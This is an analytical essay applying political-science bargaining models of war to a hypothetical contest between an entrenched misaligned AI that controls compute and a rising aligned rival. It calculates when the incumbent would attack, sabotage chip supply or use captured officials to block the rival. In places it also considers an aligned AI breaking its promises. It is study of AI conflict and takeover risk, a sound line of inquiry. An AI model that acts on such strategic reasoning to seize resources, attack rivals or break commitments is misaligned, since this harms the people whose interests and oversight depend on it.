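# Would an entrenched AI attack a rising aligned rival? Preventive war, bargaining and credible concessions

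## Two rival AI systems, and why a deal should beat a fight

In political science, the bargaining theory of war treats armed conflict as a failure of negotiation. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that each would prefer. Theorists try to explain why they don't reach it. Scholars developed the theory for wars between states, and writers on AI safety have more recently applied it to conflicts in which one or both sides are AI systems with their own aims.

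This case involves two such systems. The first, the incumbent, is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with people's. It already controls a large part of the world's computing capacity ("compute" for short) and the data centres, chip supply and electricity behind it. It may also run factories or payment systems, and some companies and officials depend on it or do what it wants. The second, the challenger, is a later AI that is aligned, meaning that it pursues aims people would endorse. It starts out much weaker, perhaps because its developers finished it after the incumbent was entrenched, but its power is growing relative to the incumbent's and both systems can see that.

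The two systems are in dispute over resources and who decides how to use them. People have a stake because the challenger would use its share for things people value and the incumbent would not. For simplicity, we treat the whole prize as one pot of size 1, so a deal is a pair of shares adding up to 1. No court or police force is strong enough to hold either system to a contract. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning only that there is no enforcer.

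### Fearon's puzzle and the bargaining range

War wastes lives and wealth even when the attacker gains from it, and both sides know this beforehand. They could instead agree on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce and share what they saved. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that most standard explanations of war don't address why the two sides fail to reach such a deal. The common explanation that the attacker expected to gain more than it would lose doesn't answer this question. Nor do the facts that no world government exists to stop wars and that rivals sometimes grow alarmingly fast.

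He illustrates the point with two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. A fight is worth $30 on average to each player, half of $100 minus the fee, so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The range of such splits is $40 wide, the sum of the two fees.

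Now suppose that the challenger AI would win a fight against the incumbent today with probability 0.1, and that a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize whoever won. The winner would take the remaining 0.8 and the loser would get nothing, so the expected value of war is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the challenger and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the incumbent. The incumbent should accept any deal that gives it more than 0.72. The challenger should accept any deal that gives it more than 0.08, and so leaves the incumbent less than 0.92. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the incumbent between 0.72 and 0.92 to fighting, and this interval is called the bargaining range. For example, a deal at 0.85 gives the incumbent 0.13 more than it could expect from attacking, and the challenger 0.07 more than it could expect from war.

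Let p be the incumbent's chance of winning and d the share of the prize that a fight would destroy. Both sides prefer a deal to a fight if the incumbent's share is between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The width of this range is d, so changing the odds moves the range without widening or narrowing it. A weak challenger is therefore no obstacle to a deal, since it will accept a small share. The bigger worry is a war that destroys little, because it leaves a narrow range of acceptable deals. If p is 0.9 and a fight would destroy 1% of the prize instead of 20%, the range shrinks to between 0.891 and 0.901. Losses that small may be plausible. If the two systems are competing for the very long future, including resources beyond Earth, the damage from one war on Earth could look small to both of them.

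The result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon states explicitly. The first is that there is some true probability of victory, which both sides would accept if they knew all the facts.

The second assumption is that neither side likes gambling, meaning that each prefers half the prize for certain to a coin flip for all or nothing, or is at least indifferent between them. Fearon finds this plausible for leaders who want to keep their territory and their jobs, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is much less clear for an AI, because nobody can yet say what attitude to risk a given training process will produce, and the assumption matters a good deal. Suppose both systems valued a share of the prize at its square, so that nine-tenths was worth 0.81 to them and a tenth only 0.01. The incumbent would then want about 0.76 of the prize for certain before it gave up its chance of total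 victory, and the challenger about 0.25. Those demands add up to slightly more than the whole prize, so there would be no bargaining range. If both systems were instead averse to risk, the range would be wider than if they were indifferent to it.

Fearon's third assumption is that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. He doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, since parties can usually pay each other off, link one issue to another, or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have used lotteries to hand out construction contracts. Compute and energy divide about as well as money does, so this assumption seems the least troublesome of the three for two AIs.

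### Why the two sides might miss the deal

If rational opponents can nearly always find a settlement that is better than fighting, something specific must stop them when they fail to reach one. Fearon argues that there are two main reasons for this failure.

One obstacle to a deal is private information, together with the temptation to lie about it. If the challenger wrongly believed that its chance of winning was 0.4, it would hold out for 0.32 of the prize. The incumbent still wants 0.72, so the two demands add up to more than the whole prize. In this example, a deal remains possible as long as the challenger puts its chance of winning no higher than 0.35. Rational opponents should be able to settle an honest disagreement quickly by showing each other their evidence. But each also gets a better deal if the other thinks it strong, and explaining its best plan of attack may make the plan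 useless. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan had good private reasons for its estimate, but the Russians would not have believed a bare announcement, and a detailed one would have given away the plan.

The other reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. This can happen even if neither side is mistaken or lying. Suppose that the incumbent and the challenger settle today on 0.85 and 0.15. A year later the challenger is stronger and would win a fight far more often than one time in ten. The old division no longer matches what each side could expect from fighting, so the challenger can ask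 for more, and the incumbent does best to give way. Both can foresee this today. The challenger would promise never to press its advantage, since it doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it is strong. Without relying on promises, the most it can offer is everything there is to divide until then. If the incumbent's later losses outweigh even that, no offer is good enough. Robert Powell, another political scientist, developed this idea into the inefficiency condition, a test of when a shift in power is too large for any peaceful deal to survive.

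The challenger's alignment does not help much. In Fearon's version, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the difficulty comes entirely from what the stronger party will have reason to do later. An aligned challenger may even have a special reason to break its word, because any resources it leaves with the incumbent go to ends that people reject. Whether it would break its word depends on how much it values keeping promises, including promises to a system like the incumbent.

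Compute also raises a version of the problem that Fearon describes for territory. Land can be both the thing in dispute and a source of military strength, so a state that gives some up today bargains from a weaker position tomorrow. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Data centres look very much like those islands, because an incumbent that gives its rival compute in exchange for peace also makes that rival stronger.

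### Preventive and preemptive war

A preventive war is an attack by a declining side to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive war is an attack by a side that believes its rival is about to attack. People use the words loosely, but the motives and remedies differ.

Fearon describes preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would prefer mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to turn away. Whether a peaceful settlement is possible depends on how much striking first improves the odds. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, and that the incumbent would win with probability 0.95 if it struck first and only 0.65 if the challenger did. The incumbent then needs 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and the challenger needs 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. These shares add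 up to more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. With a loss of this size, that happens whenever striking first raises the probability of winning by more than 0.25. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every settlement. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range of settlements, which leaves less room for other mistakes. Attacks on software might be an exception, though this is a guess about technology, because a victim that loses control of its own machines may be unable to retaliate.

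Fearon argues, against what he takes to be the usual account, that the declining side in a preventive war attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not fear a coming attack or have an advantage from surprise. His example is the Austrian and German leaders of 1914, who feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia could have tried to appease them by promising restraint, but the promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fearon does not claim that this fear caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the preventive motive made them more willing to gamble that it would.

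The preventive and preemptive motives can reinforce each other. If the challenger realizes that the incumbent has reason to attack while it still can, the challenger has reason to attack first, even if the incumbent is only considering war.

### Goldstein on war between AIs and people

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, is the fullest application of this theory to AI. It considers AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and have power on a roughly human scale. These AIs would not need a state of their own to fight a war. A single system, a swarm of copies or a large AI-run company could fight one, and so could AIs in revolt inside an existing country. Goldstein thinks strategic models of conflict stop being informative against a vastly stronger AI. His bargaining model is the one above, in which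 a fight destroys a fixed share of the prize. The paper gives the upper end of the bargaining range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the second side's value for war. The correct upper end is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides play their best strategies, though he doesn't estimate it. One of the three main causes he gives is that the two sides would disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

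Another is the power shift. AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and compute, but they sometimes gain abilities in sudden jumps, and they may come to speed up their own development. Goldstein thinks the jumps are especially dangerous, and cites later work by Fearon on how rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift. He adds that some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would themselves shift power. For example, an AI would become stronger by using a negotiated right to improve itself, or immediately weaker by accepting an off-switch.

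Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how bad a war gets. Armies often limit their wars without any formal agreement by keeping to lines both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these lines focal points. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side does best by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies can have that confidence because both sides have cities and civilians to lose. AIs may have neither, so Goldstein expects a war with them to escalate.

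He therefore proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making AIs more like people. He would also consider giving AIs property rights so that trade makes peace more valuable, bringing them into democratic institutions, or giving them a territory such as Antarctica.

When both parties are AIs, the most important difference is who has the motive to strike first. In Goldstein's case, humanity is the declining side and so has reason to attack early. In a contest between an incumbent AI and a rising challenger, the misaligned incumbent has that reason. Goldstein also proposes a cap on AI growth that people could impose for their own safety. Between two AIs, the cap would instead be a concession that the incumbent demands, and people might have to accept it on the challenger's behalf even though it would leave a misaligned system in a strong position.

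Two AI systems have more similar vulnerabilities than an AI and humans do. Both run in data centres and need power and chips, and a biological weapon can't directly harm either. Either can understand and check a rule such as "You leave my servers alone and I will leave yours." But the challenger cares about human beings and the incumbent does not, so the incumbent can threaten cities and the challenger has no equivalent target. This could make a war more destructive. It could also make the challenger more willing to settle, since only the challenger counts harm to people as a loss.

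### The case that a rational AI would compromise

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, thinks this worry starts from the wrong default. He made his case in April 2024 in the comments under Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum post sharing a paper by Leonard Dung. Barnett cites Fearon's article as grounds for optimism, arguing that war is usually more wasteful and riskier than trade, whether or not the parties share values. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as having no overlap in what they want, yet war is rarely the normal outcome in these models. On this view, being misaligned or far more powerful than its neighbours does not by itself give an AI a reason to attack. Barnett adds that most people he asks expect genetically enhanced humans, or emulations of human minds running on computers, to trade with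 ordinary people. They usually say this is because such beings would share human values, but Barnett replies that the waste of war would be reason enough to trade even without shared values.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI risk, answered in the same thread that economists have not settled why wars happen, and that many departures from the simplest model do lead to war. In his example, the AI side gives itself a 99% chance of winning and the human side gives itself 50%. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, the AI side expects to get about 0.79 of the original prize by fighting and the human side expects 0.40. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no deal can satisfy both. Barnett agreed that this generally made sense. But the example depends on people misjudging their strength, so it applies less to two AIs, unless human officials decide when the challenger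 fights.

Barnett seems to be right about a challenger whose strength is fixed. If its chance of winning stayed at 0.1 for ever, the incumbent in the running example would have no reason to attack, however alien the challenger's aims. Any deal worth more than 0.72 to the incumbent would be better than fighting, and the challenger would never gain an advantage it could use to undo the deal. The argument is weaker if the challenger is still growing. Barnett's conditions for compromise, stated under Leong's post, are that the parties are rational, have adequate information and can communicate and negotiate successfully. In Fearon's account of preventive war, both sides are rational, know everything relevant about each other and can talk for as long as they like. The declining side still attacks if it expects to lose enough, because talking gives its rival no way to commit to keeping its promises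 next year.

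## Calculating whether a deal can survive the shift in power

Every rising power creates a commitment problem of some size, but most of these problems don't end in war. A declining side that expects slightly worse terms next year usually does better by accepting them than by taking the losses of a war now. To judge whether the incumbent would attack, we need to know how far power must shift before a strike is better for it than any peaceful outcome.

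*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) gives an inequality for calculating whether a deal can survive a shift in power, and it covers many kinds of conflict. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) applies the inequality to war between states. The war version uses four numbers: the incumbent's chance of winning now, how much that chance will fall, the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and the discount factor, which is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one.

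### What a strike is worth, and the most that peace can be worth

In Powell's version, the two AIs divide a new pot of size 1 in every period, forever, instead of the single pot they have divided so far. This suits a dispute over the yearly output of data centres, power plants and factories. Either side can attack in any period. The winner of a war takes every later pot, less the share that the war destroyed, and the loser gets nothing. Neither side can commit in advance to how it will divide later pots. Both know all the numbers, so bluffing and misjudgement play no part.

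If a period is a year and the discount factor is 0.95, a pot next year is worth 0.95 of a pot today, one the year after is worth about 0.90, and the endless series adds up to 20 of today's pots. It is easier to count everything as a fraction of that total, which makes the first year's pot worth 0.05 and all the later pots together worth 0.95.

Suppose, as before, that the challenger would win a war this year with probability 0.1 and that a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A strike now is then worth 0.72 to the incumbent. Next year the challenger's chance of winning rises to 0.6 and stays there.

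If the incumbent waits, the most it can get this year is all of the year's income, worth 0.05. The challenger would agree to that, because fighting now is worth only 0.08 to it, and surviving until it is strong is worth much more than the income it gives up.

From next year on, the challenger can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war. It won't settle for less than that, whatever it promises today, so the incumbent can count on no more than 0.52 of each later pot. After discounting, the incumbent's share of those pots is worth at most 0.95 × 0.52 = 0.494.

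Peace is therefore worth at most 0.05 + 0.494 = 0.544 to the incumbent, and a strike is worth 0.72. So the incumbent attacks, even though both sides would be better off if they could lock in a permanent division of 0.85 and 0.15.

The figure of 0.544 is a ceiling on what the incumbent can get from a deal. It assumes that the incumbent takes everything in the first year and gets the best terms the challenger would accept in every later year. If the ceiling is below the value of a strike, no deal can make peace the better choice for the incumbent. Even if the ceiling is above that value, the incumbent may still strike, since it may get much less than the ceiling.

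For other numbers, let p be the incumbent's chance of winning now, s the amount by which it will fall, d the share that war destroys and w the discount factor. A strike is worth p(1 − d). After the shift, the challenger can secure (1 − p + s)(1 − d) by fighting. Peace is then worth at most

(1 − w) + w[1 − (1 − p + s)(1 − d)] = 1 − w(1 − p + s)(1 − d).

Setting the value of a strike above this ceiling and rearranging, the incumbent attacks if

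w × s(1 − d) > d + (1 − w)(1 − p)(1 − d).

This is a special case of the inefficiency condition, which Powell states in terms of what each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In a war model, that guarantee is the side's expected value from fighting. Peace fails when the challenger's guarantee next year, discounted to today, exceeds its current guarantee by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after both sides receive what they could get by fighting today. In the example, the challenger's guarantee grows from 0.08 to 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.456, an increase of 0.376. The surplus, which equals what a war would destroy, is 1 − 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.2, so peace fails.

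The 2004 paper also has a version that is easier to remember. The incumbent can secure 0.72 by fighting this year. The challenger can secure 0.48 by fighting next year, which is worth 0.456 today. Together the claims add up to 1.176, which is more than the 1 there is to divide. In the earlier example of an overconfident challenger, the claims also exceeded the prize, but that was because one side was wrong about its strength. Here both sides are right about their strength, and the claims exceed the prize because each is based on fighting at a different date.

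### How large the shift has to be

If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, w is close to 1 and the last term of the inequality nearly disappears. The incumbent then attacks if s(1 − d) > d, meaning that it gains more by fighting now instead of later than the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the challenger's chance of winning has to rise by more than 0.25 for the incumbent to attack. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is slightly higher, about 0.27. If the challenger's chance had risen only from 0.1 to 0.35, peace could have been worth up to 0.734 to the incumbent, slightly more than a strike.

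Patience matters little when the shift takes a single year. In the example, the incumbent would attack as long as it valued next year at more than about 58% of this one (a discount factor above about 0.58). The threshold depends far more on how destructive the war would be. The table keeps the discount factor at 0.95 and the challenger's starting chance at 0.1.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in the challenger's chance above which peace fails |
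|---|---|
| 1% | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 33% | 0.53 |
| 50% | no possible rise is enough |

If a war would destroy only 1% of the prize, the incumbent has reason to attack over a shift in power of two percentage points, and any growing challenger would soon exceed that limit. If a war would destroy half of the prize, the incumbent should accept the shift even if it is certain to become the weaker side.

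Powell's condition applies to open war and to any other way of locking in a share of the future that destroys part of the prize. An incumbent might sabotage the challenger's chip supply or have friendly officials outlaw its training. If such a move were as likely to succeed as a war but destroyed a twentieth of the prize instead of a fifth, a much smaller shift in power would justify it. The calculation should therefore use the incumbent's least destructive effective attack.

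Powell shows that the same inequality applies to first-strike advantages, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power.

### Why the challenger cannot pay in advance

In the example, the challenger would have to give the incumbent about 0.226 in the first year to keep the peace. The world's entire output that year is worth only 0.05, so the challenger would have to hand over about four and a half years of world output within one year.

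Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, builds a simpler model around this limit. The pot varies in size from year to year, and the rising side can offer its rival no more than the current year's pot. The amount needed to buy the rival off depends on how fast power is shifting, so the same shift can be harmless when the pot is large and lead to war when it is small. Powell notes that anything that lets the rising side transfer more now, such as credit or outside help, would ease the problem. The states and companies behind an aligned challenger might add to its payment, though payment in chips or electricity would itself shift power.

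The 2004 paper finds the same problem in different settings. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs, and a rich elite can stage a coup with little loss to itself during a recession. The poor would like to buy the rich off with low taxes. But taxes cannot fall below zero, so one year of low taxes isn't enough, and once the economy recovers and the threat of a coup fades, the poor have no reason to keep them low. The rich expect this, so they stage the coup during the recession. In a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, a party that seldom wins office but happens to hold it protects its policies with rigid procedures, which make the policies worse but stop the other party from undoing them. Powell considers the evidence for the mechanism strongest in this second setting. In American states, fiscal conservatives who expect to lose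 control of the legislature are more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending.

### When nothing is shifting

If the balance of power is the same every year, Powell's inequality cannot hold. The challenger's guarantee doesn't grow, so its discounted value next year is no higher than its value today, and the surplus from peace is never negative. This is the formal basis for Matthew Barnett's optimism, at least about a challenger of fixed strength.

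But the calculation leaves out the cost of staying armed. Powell adds a model in which each side decides every year how much to consume and how much to spend on defence, and a side that attacks and wins can stop spending on defence. If both are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of output than the two together spend on guarding against each other. Any advantage from arming for an attack makes war more tempting still. So if the incumbent and the challenger each spent an eighth of the world's output on guarding their servers, the total of 0.25 would exceed the 0.2 that a war destroys, and at least one of them would want to fight even if its prospects never changed. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to a form of dictatorship.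 Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but that its expense might still make war the better choice.

The basic model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. Powell relaxes this assumption by adding a ruling group that must share its state's winnings with a domestic rival. Suppose one group of copies or officials runs the incumbent and must leave a tenth of the incumbent's income to another group. It would keep control with probability 0.5 in peace and 0.9 after a victory. A peaceful share x is then worth only half of x to the ruling group, because it has an even chance of losing control and receiving only a tenth. A war is worth 0.72 × 0.82, or about 0.59, to the ruling group. The challenger would concede at most 0.92, which is worth only 0.46 to that group. The ruling group therefore starts a war that the incumbent as a whole would be better off without,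 even if nothing about the challenger changes.

### Who dictates terms after the shift

The incumbent reaches the ceiling of 0.544 only if it drives the hardest possible bargain even when it is the weaker side. After the shift, it would win a war with probability 0.4, and its expected payoff from fighting would be 0.32. Both sides would then prefer any incumbent share between 0.32 and 0.52 to war. If the challenger can make a final offer, it will offer 0.32, and peace is worth only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.32, or about 0.35, to the incumbent. If the two settle on the midpoint of that range, peace is worth about 0.45.

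This assumption changes the threshold more than the verdict in the example. If the challenger will dictate terms, the incumbent has reason to attack over any rise of more than about 0.02 in the challenger's chance of winning, rather than 0.27. Powell explains in the appendix to the 2006 paper that the side with more bargaining power takes a larger share of what peace saves, which helps offset a loss of strength. An incumbent that expects to lose its influence over the terms along with its military advantage has no such share to offset the loss.

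Which of these cases is closer to the truth depends on factors the model leaves out, such as who can wait longer and who can walk away from negotiations. It seems unsafe to assume that the incumbent will keep all the bargaining power after losing its military advantage. The threshold of 0.27 relies on that assumption, which is the one most favourable to peace.

The challenger's aims can help, though. The model uses the same loss from war, d, for both sides, but only the challenger counts harm to people as a loss. Suppose the challenger thought a war would destroy half of what it cares about. After the shift, a war would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to it, so it could credibly leave the incumbent as much as 0.70. Peace would then be worth up to 0.715 to the incumbent, almost exactly as much as a strike. If the challenger minded war a little more, peace could be worth more than a strike.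 This concession needs no promise, because a challenger that minds war that much would rather accept 0.30 than fight. But the incumbent has to know how much the challenger minds war, and the benefit of that reluctance has to go to the incumbent.

### What the incumbent wants

The example also assumes that the incumbent values each extra share of the prize as much as the last, but some AIs might want only a limited amount. Suppose the incumbent has no use for more than half of everything. Under the best terms it can hope for, it gets the whole pot this year and 0.52 of every pot afterwards, which is certain to satisfy it. A successful strike would also satisfy it, by leaving it with 0.8, but a strike succeeds only nine times in ten. The incumbent therefore prefers peace, and would do so as long as it wanted no more than about 0.58 of everything.

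This holds only if the incumbent can still get good terms after the shift. By then, fighting would give it a 0.4 chance of winning everything it wants. A share of 0.2 would be worth the same to it, because that is 0.4 of what it wants, so a challenger that dictated terms would offer 0.2. Over the whole future, the incumbent would then get 0.43 of full satisfaction, against 0.9 from a strike, so it would attack. It would hold off only if it could count on about 0.45 of each later pot. In this example, a modest appetite therefore lowers the floor the incumbent needs from about 0.71 to 0.45, but the incumbent still needs a floor.

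Appetites that fade gradually have mixed effects. If the incumbent valued a share of the prize at its square root, so that a quarter was worth half as much as the whole, a strike would be worth 0.80 and peace at most 0.74, so it would still attack. If the challenger valued shares the same way, it too would dislike gambling on a war, and after the shift it would settle for about 0.29 of the prize instead of 0.48. Peace would then be worth up to 0.85 to the incumbent, which would prefer it to a strike. Peace survives here mostly because the challenger is cautious and so cannot threaten war over small differences.

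On Fearon's account, two AIs that enjoy risk may have no bargaining range. Powell disagrees, because they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. The incumbent would win the whole prize with probability 0.9 and the challenger with probability 0.1. Both would prefer this to fighting, however much they like to gamble, because nothing would be destroyed. But the loser of the lottery has no reason to honour the result if it can still fight. Powell makes the same argument about prizes that can't be divided, so he counts both cases as commitment problems.

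### Gradual concessions and sudden jumps

In the example, the whole shift in power happens within a year. If it came in small steps, the two AIs might adjust their deal a little each time. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studies a case in which small steps do keep the peace. Two states bargain over territory every year, and the territory each one holds this year determines its chance of winning a war next year. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. One concession might seem bound to lead to the next, as the Finns feared in 1939.

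Fearon proves that the two states never fight if each small change in territory causes only a small change in the odds of winning. The state making the demands asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between yielding and fighting. For example, suppose that the challenger makes the demands, that its chance of winning equals its share of the world's compute, and that a war would leave the incumbent worse off by a fifth of the total prize whether it won or lost. When the challenger has a tenth of the compute, a war is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 to the incumbent. If the incumbent lets the challenger's share rise to 0.11, it keeps 0.89 of this year's pot and starts next year in a position worth 0.69. With a weight of 0.05 on this year and 0.95 on the future, these are together worth 0.05 × 0.89 + 0.95 × 0.69, which is also 0.70. The challenger can therefore gain one percentage point a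 year without provoking a war, and would take fifty years to get from a tenth to six-tenths. It would not push for more, because it would lose more from a war than from the delay.

Peace holds in Fearon's model because the challenger grows only through what the incumbent concedes, so if the challenger limits its demands, it also limits how fast power shifts. In Powell's example, the challenger grows whatever either side does. A challenger that needs the incumbent's chips to improve is closer to Fearon's case, while one that improves through its own research is closer to Powell's.

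Fearon's model suggests that the first kind of challenger could lose everything without a war. When extra territory adds little to a state's odds of winning a war, the two sides settle into a stable division, roughly a balance of power. When it adds a great deal, the side that starts out larger usually takes over the smaller one gradually and without fighting. If compute affects the odds that strongly, an incumbent that starts with most of it might not need to attack a weak challenger. It could demand a little more each year until the challenger had nothing left.

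The peaceful result also breaks down if a small concession sharply changes the odds of winning a war. In Fearon's example, two states lie on either side of a mountain range or a river, and the first piece of land on the far side gives its holder a large military advantage. For the AIs, the equivalent might be the last block of compute that the challenger needs to train a far more capable successor. However carefully the two negotiate up to that point, handing over that block would shift power too much for the peace to hold.

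The models differ on how large a jump in power must be to cause war. In Fearon's model, very patient states can go to war over a jump of any size, because war causes a fixed loss that looks tiny next to an endless future. Powell objects that this would make nearly every ridge and river a cause of war. If war instead destroys a fixed share d of everything that follows, and the declining side makes the offers, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when war destroys a fifth. If the rising side makes the offers, a jump of any size can still be enough. It is hard to say which assumption about losses fits two AIs fighting over the long-run future, because nobody knows whether the damage from such a war would fade or last.

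### Slow growth can also end in war

These results suggest that only abrupt changes are dangerous. In the 2004 paper, Powell doubted that ordinary economic growth shifts military power fast enough to cause a war in this way, though he admitted that plausible numbers are hard to find for such simple models. According to the handbook chapter, the required shift may look implausibly large. Actors in decline can also move resources from consumption to arms, which may offset part of the shift. An incumbent AI could do the same by moving compute from its other projects to defence. Two cases in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, fit this view. Japan and Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s without building powerful militaries, and Washington never treated their growth as a threat. Iran is not catching up economically,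 but a decision to build nuclear weapons would abruptly transform its position.

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that even a relatively slow shift in power can cause a war if it is persistent enough. He analysed shifts that play out over any number of periods and found a condition that guarantees war in more cases than earlier work had identified. This brings the bargaining models closer to power transition theory, an older theory that emphasises long-term changes in the strength of states.

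The running example shows how this can happen if the challenger's chance of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.6 over ten years, by 0.05 a year. Each step is far below the threshold of 0.27, so every step passes the single-year test. After one year, the challenger could expect only 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 from a war, and the ceiling on the value of peace based on that figure is about 0.89.

But the challenger will not accept 0.12 for long. In the tenth year it can insist on 0.48, and no earlier promise can prevent this. The most the incumbent can get from peace is therefore everything for ten years and 0.52 afterwards. The ten years are worth 0.40 to it and the rest is worth 0.31, for a total of 0.713. Striking now is worth 0.72, so the incumbent attacks. If the rise took eleven years, peace would be worth up to 0.727 and could just survive, but only if the challenger gave up its entire income for more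 than a decade. If the challenger could dictate terms at the end, the incumbent would attack over a rise lasting as long as seventeen years, even if the incumbent could take everything in the meantime.

Patience now matters a great deal. With a discount factor of 0.90, the ten-year rise does not lead to war as long as the incumbent gets the best possible terms, and only a rise of five years or less does. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a rise lasting 53 years is fast enough to cause war. An AI that cared about the far future nearly as much as the present would find almost any lasting decline worth fighting over, provided the total change was large enough compared with the damage from war. Human governments that face elections may tolerate a slow decline that such an AI would not.

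Krainin also finds that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose that the challenger's chance of winning will stay at 0.1 for a decade and then jump to 0.6 when a new group of data centres opens, and that both sides know the date. Until then, a yearly deal that gives the incumbent 0.85 is better for it than a strike. It loses nothing by waiting, because it can still attack on the same terms later. It will keep the deal for nine years and attack in the tenth. People relying on the deal could therefore infer very little from the nine peaceful years about whether it would hold in the year before the data centres open.

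## Choosing when to strike

An incumbent loses nothing by waiting only if it can attack later on the same terms, which is seldom possible when the challenger is growing. As the challenger gains copies, backers and better defences, an attack becomes less likely to succeed and does more damage. An incumbent that foresees this may do best to attack before the challenger becomes a threat.

### Why the weakest rival is in the most danger

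Before the running example begins, the challenger is a new system with few chips. If it would win a fight with probability 0.02 and suppressing it would destroy 2% of the prize, a strike is worth 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96, to the incumbent. Any deal that gives the incumbent between 0.96 and 0.98 of the prize is better for both sides than a fight. Avoiding a fight saves only 0.02, because there is so little to destroy.

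A saving this small can't make up for much loss of power later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the inefficiency condition rules out every peaceful deal if the challenger's chance of winning is about to rise by slightly more than two percentage points, say from 0.02 to 0.043. On these numbers, the challenger's small size makes it a target, even though a 4% chance of winning would hardly look dangerous and its developers might think it too small to provoke the incumbent.

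Suppose the challenger's chance is 0.02 this year, 0.1 next year and 0.6 every year after that, as in the running example, and a strike does 2% damage this year and 20% in any later year. The last column of the table adds the income of every year before the strike, all of which goes to the incumbent.

| When the incumbent strikes | Challenger's chance | Share destroyed | Value of the strike at that date | Value counted from this year |
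|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.02 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Next year | 0.1 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| The year after | 0.6 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Never | – | – | – | at most 0.57 |

Most of the loss from waiting a year comes from the extra damage. A strike next year would be worth 0.88 at that date if only the odds changed, and 0.78 if only the damage changed. Damage seems likely to rise in an open war, since a larger rival can resist for longer and owns more that fighting would wreck. A rise seems less likely if one blow could disable the rival's software however large the rival had grown. But even if a strike destroyed only 2% at every date, a year's delay would lower its value from 0.96 to 0.89, measured from this year.

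A slower rise doesn't help the challenger much. If the challenger needed ten years to reach a chance of 0.1, and the incumbent took all the income until then, a strike at the end of the ten years would be worth 0.83 today. The wait would have to last 39 years to match an immediate strike.

This is also why Goldstein leaves very unequal contests out of his analysis. The costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, until the stronger side is like a person stepping on an ant-hill. The arithmetic still works at that extreme, but the answer is trivial. If a strike destroyed nothing, there would be no surplus from peace, and a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point in the challenger's chance would be enough to cause an attack. But people leave most ant-hills alone, and an incumbent would have no more reason to attack a tiny rival that was never going to grow.

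### The advantage of moving first

Even a rival of fixed strength can be in danger if surprise helps the attacker. Let p be the incumbent's chance of winning when neither side has surprise on its side. Attacking first adds f to a side's chance, and being attacked subtracts f. The incumbent can then expect (p + f)(1 − d) from attacking first, and the challenger can expect (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Each needs at least that much to leave the other alone. The two demands add up to (1 + 2f)(1 − d), which is more than the whole prize when

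2f(1 − d) > d.

This is the condition that ruled out a deal in the earlier example of preemption, where f was 0.15 and d was 0.2.

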